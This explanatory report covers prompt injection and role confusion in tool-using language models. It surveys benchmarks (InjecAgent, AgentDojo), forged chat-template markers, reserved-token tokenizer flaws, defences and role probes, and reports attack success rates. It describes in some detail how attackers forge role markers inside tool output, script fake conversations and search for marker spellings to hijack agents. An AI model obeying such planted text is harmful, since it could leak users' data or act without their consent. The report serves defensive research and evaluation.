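# Role confusion and context manipulation in tool-using language models

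## How a tool-using model receives its text

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Companies turn such models into assistants by connecting them to tools, which are programs the model can call to search the web, read a mailbox, run code or pay a bill. The model receives everything it works from as one sequence of text: the developer's rules, the user's request, its own earlier output and the tools' results, which may include text written by strangers. A stranger who gets the right words into that sequence can sometimes change what the assistant does next. Because the assistant can act, the harm may be a stolen file or an unauthorized payment rather than just a bad answer.

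Role confusion occurs when a model attributes text to the wrong speaker. Context manipulation is an attack in which someone corrupts the history, memory, tool descriptions or documents that the model treats as authoritative. Both depend on how text reaches the model, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

### One request as a list of messages

In this example, an email assistant has two tools, one that searches the inbox and one that sends mail. Its developer has written a short set of rules, including one that files go only to people the user has chosen. The user asks the assistant to look for any email about the March report and then send the report to the accountant. When the assistant finishes, the application (the ordinary software around the model) holds five messages.

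| | Role | Content | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Rules for the assistant, and a description of each tool | The developer |
| 2 | user | The request about the March report | The user |
| 3 | assistant | A call to the inbox tool, with search terms | The model |
| 4 | tool | Two emails that mention the report | The mail program, passing on whatever the senders wrote |
| 5 | assistant | A call to the sending tool, with the report attached | The model |

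A role is the speaker label on a stretch of text. OpenAI splits the system role in two, with "system" for its own messages and "developer" for those of the customer who builds the application. This report uses "system" for both, because the distinction rarely matters for the attacks described here. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and that text has its own role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a loop for using tools. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, and the application runs the tool, appends the result as a new message with the tool role, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

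Message 5 is the one to worry about. Nobody can unsend an email, and the model composes that call after reading message 4.

### The same request as one stream

The model doesn't receive a table. It accepts only tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its vocabulary, in a single line from first to last. Software therefore has to flatten the list, and it does so by a chat template, a fixed format that turns messages with roles into one stream of tokens. OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the documentation for the format of its gpt-oss models, shows this from the programmer's side: the programmer builds a conversation out of message objects, each with a role, and a renderer converts the whole thing into tokens. For the email assistant the stream looks roughly like this, with the template's own characters described in words:

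> opening marker · system · rules and tool descriptions · closing marker · opening marker · user · the request about the March report · closing marker · opening marker · assistant · the call to the inbox tool · closing marker · opening marker · tool · the text of both emails · closing marker · opening marker · assistant · …

The model continues the text from the last word, and its continuation becomes message 5. Role markers are the characters that open or close a message and name its role.

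Chat templates mark roles with reserved tokens, also called special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that only the template can insert. This guards against someone starting a new message in the middle of an email by typing a marker's characters. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits those typed characters into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives a forged marker and a real one as different input. The role name after the opening marker, such as "user", is usually an ordinary token.

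A model could identify who is speaking at any point by looking back to the most recent reserved token and reading the role name that follows. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer (the network design behind these models) could do this with only two layers. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it. In ordinary conversations, text labeled as the user's also sounds like a user, so a model that relies on style will be right nearly every time.

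### What the application knows

The application received the user's request through one channel, ran the inbox tool itself, and labeled each message when it stored it, so it has a record of where message 4 came from. OpenAI states explicitly that the application always sets the role from outside, whereas the model generates the content of its own messages. The model has to infer the source of message 4 from tokens, using whatever method it learned in training.

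The role label records the channel through which text arrived, so for tool output it gives little information about the author. Message 4 has the role "tool" whether a colleague or a thief wrote the emails. A message labeled "user" may also contain text the user didn't write. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity without noticing that its last line is a request to search the user's mail and forward the results. OpenAI wants the model to treat such a passage as quoted text and to ask before acting on it. Developers can also submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

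### The instruction hierarchy

Labels matter because they give text its authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each label should convey to the model. User text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Assistant text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue from, and reasoning is its own thinking, which it should act on. Tool text is outside material that the model should take into account but never obey. The instruction hierarchy turns these distinctions into a rule for conflicts, under which system text outranks user text and tool output is treated only as information.

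OpenAI's version has more levels. Fixed rules that no message can override come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines that context can displace. When two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. Tool output, quoted text, images, attached files and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Ye and colleagues describe assistant text as something the model trusts. A model can rely on its earlier messages without treating them as instructions, but an attacker who can fake those messages gains influence that the formal ranking doesn't show.

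A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in tool output, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to respect the project's README file. OpenAI therefore lets users delegate authority to tool output, even implicitly, and asks the model to judge each case. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when the user might have intended them but the side effects could be serious. A file that tells coding assistants how to work on the project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user tells the assistant to follow a company wiki page, but an intruder has since edited the page to include an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication.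 The assistant should stop and check before following that instruction, even though the user did delegate authority to the page.

The hierarchy describes how a model should behave. OpenAI also trains models to rank instructions by trust, but it acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

The problem predates roles in tool-using assistants. In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison discussed examples by Riley Goodside in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside had instructed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to translate a text that contained an order to ignore the translation and print something else. GPT-3 followed the order in the text, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection"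 after SQL injection, an old attack on software that inserts a visitor's input into a database command, which lets the visitor write part of the command. Applications built on GPT-3 combined a fixed instruction with a user's text in the same way.

Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never reads the data as a command. Simon Willison wanted the same separation in language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. Role labels mark where instructions end and data begins, but the model still receives both in one stream.

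In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could also plant instructions in material that somebody else's assistant would later retrieve, such as a web page, a code repository, or an email sent to the victim. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, and on applications of their own. Those systems are now out of date, but the description of the attacker has lasted. The attacker needs no access to the victim's conversation and only has to leave text where the assistant will find it.

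### What the attacker controls

In the standard threat model, therefore, the attacker controls only some of the text that the model will read. For the email assistant, that text is the body of one email. The attacker can't edit the developer's rules or the user's request, alter the model, or insert a reserved token if the software around the model works correctly. Edelman and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, someone who sets up a website or sends an email and waits for a model to read it.

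An attacker may control only part of a tool result. In an example from *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a patient asks an assistant for reviews of a dentist, and the attacker can write the body of a review but not the reviewer's name or the star rating. Attackers also differ in what they know. In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), some know the user's name or the assistant's list of tools, though this knowledge helped only marginally with the models of 2024.

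Suppose the attacker wants the March report sent to ATTACKER ADDRESS. The attacker can try this in three ways with the same email, and a defence against one may not work against another.

The email's sender can openly identify themselves as someone outside the company and ask the assistant to send the report to ATTACKER ADDRESS. A model that correctly classifies the email as tool output and follows the hierarchy will not comply. If a model does comply, it has broken the rule, but it may still have identified the source of the text correctly.

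In role spoofing, the email's author imitates another role's markers, its style, or both. The email starts with a few harmless lines, followed by text made to look as if the tool's message had ended and the user had begun a new one, asking for the report to go to ATTACKER ADDRESS. Edelman and colleagues observe that this exploits the hierarchy rather than bypassing it. A model that faithfully obeys users will also obey the forged message once it has misjudged the source. The developer's rule doesn't help, because the user appears to have chosen the recipient. The principle that later instructions override earlier ones of the same rank doesn't help either, because the forged request comes after the genuine one.

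Context manipulation can work through false information alone, without a command or an attempt to pose as the user. Suppose a user asks a model to send a report to their accountant, and an email the model reads through a tool states that the accountant's address has changed to ATTACKER ADDRESS. The model can correctly attribute the request to the user and the claim to the tool, treat the tool output as information, as it should, and still send the report to the wrong person. The email's sender may pose as the accountant, but the text's role is still "tool". A check on whether the instruction to send the report came from the user would correctly pass.

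### Scoring an attack

Researchers compare attacks and defences mainly by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their stated goal. An assistant that never opens an email would get the best possible score, zero, despite being useless, so Debenedetti and colleagues report two more figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and with no side effects from the attack. If the email assistant sends the report to the accountant alone, the case counts towards utility under attack. If it sends the report to both the accountant and the attacker, the case counts only as a successful attack. If it gives up halfway, the case counts towards neither, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

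Benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful attack. In InjecAgent, an attack succeeds if the assistant calls the attacker's tools. Zhan and colleagues built 1,054 test cases by pairing 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, 30 that do direct harm and 32 that steal data. Each test assumes that the assistant has already made the right tool call for the user, gives it the poisoned result, and records its next action. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the assistant calls the harmful tool. Data theft takes two steps, fetching the private data and sending it off, and GPT-4 makes up the tool's reply between them. An assistant built on GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% of theft cases and the second in 97.7% of those, so it completed the theft in 31.9% of theft cases. Attacks on it succeeded in 24% of all cases, and in 47% when the researchers began the attacker's instruction with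 a stock phrase telling the model to disregard everything earlier. These figures describe models from before 2025 and are not evidence about current ones.

Some of the weaker models in InjecAgent produced output that didn't parse as any action. Zhan and colleagues exclude such output from their headline rate and report a second rate over all cases. The second rate equals the first multiplied by the share of valid outputs, so a model with a headline rate of 40% and 60% valid output has a rate of 24% over all cases. Both rates are correct, but a reader comparing two papers needs to know which one each paper reports.

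AgentDojo asks for more before it counts an attack as successful. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking), each with data that the assistant's actions really change. The assistant gets a user task and has to plan and execute it from the start, in some cases through as many as 18 tool calls, and meets the planted text along the way. Within each environment they crossed every user task with every attacker goal:

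40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

Afterwards, fixed code checks the environment to see, for example, whether the money moved or the email went out. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the assistant might fool the judge too. It is still widely used. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts its current size at over 900 combinations, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports results on it for 13 models from six providers.

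InjecAgent and AgentDojo can score the same assistant differently. If an assistant calls the attacker's tool but fails to finish the attacker's task, the attack may count as a success in InjecAgent and a failure in AgentDojo. An assistant that plans too poorly to open the poisoned email looks safe in AgentDojo, whereas InjecAgent would have shown it the email. A less capable assistant can therefore appear more resistant to attack than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, when more capable models tended to be easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a partial correction available in AgentDojo, in which researchers give the assistant the attacker's task as an ordinary user request to see whether it can complete the task.

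Both benchmarks express the attacker's goal as an instruction to the assistant. A low attack success rate on either is evidence that a model resists planted commands, open or disguised, but very weak evidence that it resists false information, such as an email that gives a false address for the accountant.

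## Forged role markers in tool output

The email assistant's application wraps every tool result in genuine markers, so everything between them should count as tool output. An attacker who wants to speak as the user has to break out of that wrapping from the inside. Partway through the email they write a closing marker of their own, which makes the tool's message appear to end early. They follow it with an opening marker and a more trusted role, either "user" or "system", and then give the instruction:

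> opening marker · tool · a few harmless lines · *forged closing marker* · *forged opening marker* · user · INSTRUCTION WITH ATTACKER ADDRESS · closing marker · opening marker · assistant · …

The real closing marker at the end of the email now appears to close the false user message. The text just before the model's turn then looks like a new request from the user, and the model responds to it with its next tool call.

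Edelman and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, which it closely resembles. If a website puts a visitor's name between quotation marks in a database command, a visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The forged closing marker is meant to end the tool output early in the same way. But a database follows a fixed grammar, so programmers can make sure that nothing a visitor types ends the name. A language model has learned from examples where messages begin and end. It may accept a forged boundary because the text contains the real reserved token, or only because the text looks like a marker. A defence against one kind of forgery may not stop the other.

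### How much the markers add

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested nine models to measure what forged markers add to an ordinary injection. Six have open weights, so anyone can read their chat templates: Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2. The other three, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are closed. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

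The researchers planted four kinds of text. The simplest was a plain instruction with a stock phrase in front telling the model to ignore everything earlier. The second had the same words in the target model's own template, with the stock phrase as a false system message and the instruction as a false user message. The third was an invented conversation that led up to the instruction, with the role names written as ordinary words, and the fourth was that conversation in the model's template. These are the average attack success rates over the six open models:

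| Planted text | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 15.13% | 45.90% | 5.18% | 32.05% |
| Invented conversation | 7.7% | 52.33% | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, forged markers raised the attack success rate against GLM-4.5 from 0% to 57.3%, but against Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute the Grok-2 result to the model's template, which has little more than a light separator between messages and so gives an attacker little to imitate. That explanation fits InjecAgent better than AgentDojo, where imitating the same template raised the success rate against Grok-2 from 6.1% to 19.3%.

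An attacker who talks to a model directly can persuade it over several turns, but an attacker using indirect injection, such as a planted email, gets one attempt and can't reply. Forged role markers get around this limit by letting the attacker write both sides of a conversation in advance. A fake user asks about a task, a fake assistant explains that the task requires PRIVATE DETAIL, and the fake user tells it to go ahead. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation of this kind for each attacker instruction, then checked the conversations by hand.

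On InjecAgent, the conversation did worse than the bare instruction when both were plain text, but better when both had role markers. Without markers, the conversation worked on few models. The difference was clearest for Llama 4, where the conversation succeeded in 16.6% of cases as plain text and 88.3% in the model's own template. Adding the conversation didn't always help, though. Against Kimi K2 on AgentDojo, the forged instruction alone succeeded in 29.3% of cases and the forged conversation in 13.9%.

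Some templates also have markers for reasoning and tool calls, which attackers can forge. When the researchers added a short piece of fake reasoning to the forged instruction, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-235B on AgentDojo rose from 54.8% to 66.1%, and adding the beginning of a fake tool call raised it to 69.4%. The same additions slightly lowered the success rate against gpt-oss.

These attacks usually also stop the model from completing the user's own task. Qwen3-235B completed 80.7% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack, 50.9% when the tool output held a plain injection and 28.3% when it held one with forged role markers. Kimi K2 fell from 77.2% to 71.5% and then to 35.0%. The markers made little difference with gpt-oss, because any injection led it to make extra tool calls and cut its completed tasks from 66.7% to below 20%. These failures may alert the user that something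 went wrong, for example when the accountant never receives the report.

### Attackers who don't know the template

An attacker often can't tell which model will read the email, so Chang and colleagues tried each of seven open templates on every model. Against open models on InjecAgent, another model's template often did worse than plain text. On AgentDojo it often did better, especially when the two templates were alike. For example, attacks on Qwen3-235B succeeded 47.0% of the time with Kimi K2's template, 54.8% with Qwen's own and 17.5% with plain text. Wrapping the instruction in several templates at once beat plain text on all three models where they tried it, and gave steadier results than guessing a single template.

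Closed models were also vulnerable to borrowed templates. On AgentDojo, the template from OpenAI's gpt-oss raised the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates similar to those of their open relatives. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't fit it well. On AgentDojo, five of the seven templates did worse against that model than plain text, and the best template reached only 10.3%.

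In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched for effective templates automatically instead of guessing them. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's template and can only send queries and read the replies. To test candidates harmlessly, they told a model to number its replies, then planted text indicating that it had already given its second. If the model numbered its next reply "three", it had accepted the fake turn as real. On AgentDojo, mostly against closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the templates they found succeeded in 79.76% of cases on average, compared with 54.09% for an unmodified template from a related open model and 38.46% for ChatInject's format. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the notable exception, and Deng and colleagues think it was too weak at following complex instructions to carry out the attacker's.

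Deng and colleagues also ran the search outside the benchmark, against 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company, and found 70 vulnerabilities, including unauthorized commands and leaks of private data. In one case, a comment they planted on a public web page gave them full control of the cloud desktop where an agent was summarizing the page. They say the vendors have confirmed the vulnerabilities.

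Defences that only add words to the prompt did badly in both studies. Chang and colleagues tried three of them on Qwen3-235B and Grok-3: a warning about injected instructions, delimiters around tool output, and a repeat of the user's request after it. With any of these in place, forged markers still succeeded more often than a plain injection with no defence. Deng and colleagues put delimiters around tool output for GPT-4.1 in AgentDojo's office environment. Plain injection then succeeded in 12.99% of cases, and their own attack in 76.62%. A delimiter marks everything inside it as data, but a forged closing marker makes the text after it appear to lie outside.

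Filters and detectors did better but had drawbacks. Two detectors lowered the success of every attack Chang and colleagues tried, but a detector discards the whole tool result once it flags anything, so the assistant loses the emails the user asked about. A filter that deletes only exact matches of known markers would miss altered ones. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models tested. Deng and colleagues' templates succeeded in 50% of cases against Qwen-Flash behind a filter that stripped tags.

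### The same characters as one token or several

Some altered markers still work, which suggests that their appearance matters, but another test by Chang and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they rewrote the templates with look-alike characters from other alphabets, the success rate fell to about that of plain text, from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3-235B. The substitution changed both the characters and the tokens, so the test can't show which the model had relied on.

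Reserved tokens protect a conversation only if the tokenizer never produces them from typed text, and the tokenizers of open-weight models usually do so by default. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models. With default settings, every one turned a marker typed into a user's message into the real reserved token. An attacker can therefore write a boundary that looks identical to a genuine one to the model.

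Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built InjecAgent, tested this weakness in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. In the Qwen3 tokenizer, the twelve characters of the opening marker can become either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both versions decode to the same text, so the email and the server's log look the same either way. The experimenters can therefore change the tokens without changing the characters.

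Their forged text closes the tool message, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction and then opens a user message. In the condition they call Reserved, each forged marker reaches the model as the real reserved token, which is what vLLM, a widely used program for running models, does by default. In Split, the tokenizer cuts each forged marker into ordinary tokens. Splitting also makes the text between 7 and 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model by itself. The third condition, Matched, controls for this. It keeps the reserved tokens but cuts up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool output until the text is exactly as long as in Split. The identity gap is then

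identity gap = attack success rate in Matched − attack success rate in Split.

It measures what the reserved token is worth to the attacker when the characters and the number of tokens stay the same.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was tested on the 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wants a harmful tool call. The attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases in Reserved and 97.8% in Matched, so the extra tokens barely reduced the success rate. In Split, which had exactly the same text as Matched but without the reserved tokens, the attack succeeded in 39.7% of cases, a drop of 58.2 percentage points from Matched (calculated before rounding).

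Zhan and colleagues ran the test on four open-weight models, with a plain-text injection for comparison:

| Model | Attacker's goal | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| | data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
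| | data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| | data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| | data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

On the first three models, most of the attack's effect comes from the reserved token. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, forged markers in ordinary tokens were less effective than no markers. The result held when the researchers moved the extra tokens next to the marker, used other forged messages on Llama-3.1, and ran the models on different software.

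The gap is smaller on AgentDojo, where the assistant has to complete the attacker's whole task. Over 409 pairs of tasks, it was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. The attack succeeds less often on AgentDojo overall, which leaves less room for a gap. In the banking environment, for instance, it worked on Llama-3.1 in 19.1% of cases in Matched and 6.7% in Split.

### Where the authority comes from

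A model looks up a learned list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and computes with that vector. In all 510 direct-harm cases, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers.

On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the proper vectors and in 96.1% with the vector of a reserved token unrelated to opening or closing a message. The vector of the most similar ordinary token gave 98.4%. But when the researchers averaged the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker, success fell to 58.4%. The attack's success on this model therefore depends on the kind of vector at the boundary, and neither the marker's spelling nor its exact identity matters much. On Qwen3-8B the differences were smaller. The attack succeeded in 84.1% of cases with the proper vectors, 86.9% with another reserved token's vector, and 78.2%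 with the similar ordinary token's vector, the same as Split. These tests change vectors inside the model, which an attacker who only writes emails can't do.

Zhan and colleagues think that models acquire this habit when companies train them to be assistants. During that training, reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries, so the vector can become a signal that a new speaker has started and may be giving instructions. In all three models they compared before and after the training, using a reserved marker increased the model's preference for the attacker's tool only afterwards. The size of the change varied widely between models, and three pairs are a small sample.

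Qwen3-8B remains the exception, because the attack worked almost as well on it when the markers became ordinary tokens. In Split, the attack still beat plain text by 55 points on direct harm. The attack's effect on this model evidently comes mostly from the wording of the marker. Changing the case of a single letter in each marker reduced the effect by 39 points, while the same change altered the result by less than 5 points on the other three families.

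Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues switched the reasoning off, success in Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, success with reserved tokens rose slightly, and the gap between them widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. A reserved token seems to affect the model immediately. Without one, the model has to infer from the text that a new message has begun, and the reasoning lets it reach that wrong conclusion. The gap on Qwen3-8B also depended on the forged text. One alternative text produced a gap of 18.8 points, and another produced none.

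Deng and colleagues had earlier concluded that the attack relies on text shaped like a tag and doesn't need reserved tokens. When they split the markers into single characters, also on Qwen3-8B, the probability that the model would generate the attacker's tool call went from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they removed the brackets from the markers instead, it dropped to 0.05%.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement and got nearly the same result on Qwen3-8B, a fall from 99.998% to 99.860%. But Deng and colleagues had kept only cases in which the attack already worked and a plain injection failed. In the repeat, the probability started above 99% on every such case, so the test could hardly detect a weaker attack. On Llama-3.1, the same measurement fell from 95.52% to 55.72%. When Zhan and colleagues let Qwen3-8B run normally, splitting the markers into characters lowered the attack's success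 rate by 54 percentage points. The two Qwen3-8B results are compatible because the probability test, as Zhan and colleagues repeated it, supplies the start of a tool call and measures only which tool is likely to come next. In a normal run, the model may never start a tool call. Deng and colleagues were right that the shape of the text matters a great deal on Qwen3-8B, but their test couldn't show that the reserved token doesn't matter.

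Yang and colleagues also find that a forged marker's appearance can matter more than whether it uses reserved tokens. They planted instructions in material that five open-weight models had to classify or answer questions about, and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a given string. When the system message only described the task, the instruction succeeded in 62.4% of cases on its own, 92.8% behind markers written in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% behind markers written in reserved tokens. Imitating the markers' appearance therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and using reserved tokens added another 7.1.

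The relative success rates on Llama-3.1-8B changed when the system message included a warning that the user's text was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it. Plain instructions then succeeded in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% for those with role markers in ordinary tokens and 98.3% for those with reserved tokens. The warning had no effect on gpt-oss-20b, which followed nearly every injection in any form. Reserved tokens can therefore get an injection past a model that has been trained or told to ignore instructions in the text, but they add little when the model already follows plain injections.

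This explains only part of the disagreement. On the same Llama model, markers in ordinary tokens raised attack success from 63.2% to 99.7% in Yang and colleagues' first setting but lowered it from 51.6% to 39.7% in Zhan and colleagues' direct-harm cases. The injected text was in a user's message and asked for a string in the first setting, while in the second it was in tool output and asked for a tool call. Neither team varied the text's location and the request separately. The reserved token clearly adds authority on several models, but the effect of a marker's appearance seems to depend on the setting as well as the model.

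### What the tokenizer setting protects

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models and the software to run them, offers a setting called split_special_tokens that makes the tokenizer cut typed markers into ordinary tokens. Turning it on moves a system from the Reserved condition to the Split condition, and is the usual recommendation against forged markers.

The setting acts only on tokens that a model's configuration declares "special". Many models also have single tokens that mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning, but their configurations often list these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, so the setting doesn't split them and gives no error. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, whose tokenizers fall into 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these configurations, which cover 255 of the models, an attacker could still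 place at least one such token, and typically four. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are among the models affected, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss are not. In a separate audit of 256 models, Yang and colleagues similarly found that 56.6% were still open to forgery with the setting on.

The tokens that get through are the ones that mark tool results, which can contain text from strangers. An attacker can use them to end the real tool result and start a false one, in which the mail program, for example, appears to report a new address for the accountant. Zhan and colleagues built a forged message from these tokens alone and found identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tried. The attack is 18 to 51 points weaker than a false system message, perhaps because a false tool result still has only a tool's authority.

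Both teams propose a fuller repair, in which the application encodes text from untrusted sources separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that cannot turn typed characters into reserved tokens. The application must know which parts of the prompt came from those sources. It must also send tokens rather than text to the model, because a second pass through the normal tokenizer would restore the reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues warn against calling the tokenizer's inner routine directly as a shortcut, because it works on the markers a programmer would test but drops leading spaces and deletes emoji.

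The repair has little effect on ordinary use. It changed no token in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, and assistants completed 69.0% of their tasks with it and 64.9% without, a difference well within chance. Yang and colleagues also asked models to copy, count or redact markers in a passage, as an assistant that reads server logs might have to. Models got 59.9% of these questions right with the repaired tokenizer, but only 2.2% when a filter had deleted the markers from the text. However, the repair made false system messages more effective in their tests, raising the average success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The real reserved tokens had apparently worked against the attacker, and without them the same words stayed inside the user's message, where the models were more likely to follow them.

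A determined attacker can recover most of what the repair takes away. Zhan and colleagues searched through 115 to 133 alternative spellings of the markers for each model, none of which produces a reserved token, chose the best on one set of cases and tested it on another. For comparison, they also tried six spellings that they had fixed in advance. These are the attacker's best success rates on direct harm:

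| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed spellings | Defence, after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

After the search, the defence removed 5.8 points on Llama-3.1 and only 1.6 on GLM-4.5, although a test of just the six fixed spellings would have suggested that it nearly halved successful attacks on Llama-3.1. The repair is still worth making because it takes almost no effort and stops anyone who copies a published template, but it can't be the only protection against a stranger's email triggering the tool that sends files.

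Zhan and colleagues' results apply to open-weight models that an organization runs on its own machines, where it controls the tokenizer. A company that sells access to a closed model runs the tokenizer, and its customers send text without seeing the tokens. Some hosted services reject text that contains reserved markers. But Edelman and colleagues found that forged markers still fool current closed models even when the tokenizer treats the markers as ordinary text.

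## How models judge who is speaking

Forged markers fool many models even when the markers contain no reserved tokens, so those models must be identifying speakers by something other than those tokens. Ye and colleagues argue that they rely mainly on how the text sounds. On this account, a command planted in a web page works because it reads like something a user would type, so the model treats it as the user's despite the tool marker in front of it.

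A model that obeys a planted instruction may have misidentified the instruction's source, or identified it correctly and obeyed anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the model's behavior alone, so they need a way to measure the role it assigned to the text.

### Role probes

For every token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates some property of the text from these numbers. A role probe estimates which role the model has assigned to a token.

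Ordinary conversations are poor training material for a role probe because their markers and style nearly always match, so a probe could score well just by recognizing questions. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 non-conversational passages of web text and put each one inside the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The probe then predicted the role from the activations of a single token in the passage. Because the same words appeared under every role, the probe could rely only on the markers' effect on the activations.

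The probe is a logistic regression. For a token with activations h, it computes

P(role r) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights w and b for each one. The probability for the user role is the token's user score, which Ye and colleagues call "Userness". The reasoning, assistant and tool scores work the same way.

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also picked out the roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training. One of these was a two-turn exchange about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. They ran the exchange through the model with the correct markers, with no markers at all, and with everything inside one pair of user markers. These are the average scores for the role in which each stretch of text was originally written:

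| Markers | Reasoning text, reasoning score | User text, user score | Assistant text, assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| All marked as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

The probe had learned only from markers, but removing them hardly changed its readings. In the last row, which matters most for security, the reasoning text sat inside a user message but had a user score of just 2%.

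One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues ran 200 real conversations through four open-weight models. This time they put each whole conversation inside tool markers, where an injected command would be.

| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
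| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user score in the middle column stayed between 76% and 88%. It would be close to zero if the markers decided the role. The markers changed the score by about 12 points on gpt-oss-20b and 3 on gpt-oss-120b, far too little to outweigh the style. Text in the assistant's style was even harder to relabel, and kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% inside tool markers.

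Ye and colleagues conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being that role. A footnote in their paper makes the safer claim that markers and style push the activations in overlapping directions. A linear probe reads one direction for each role, so a model could represent the true role separately in a way this probe doesn't detect. Edelman and colleagues also found that probes trained on single messages were inconsistent, and got better results by training on whole conversations.

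### Forged reasoning

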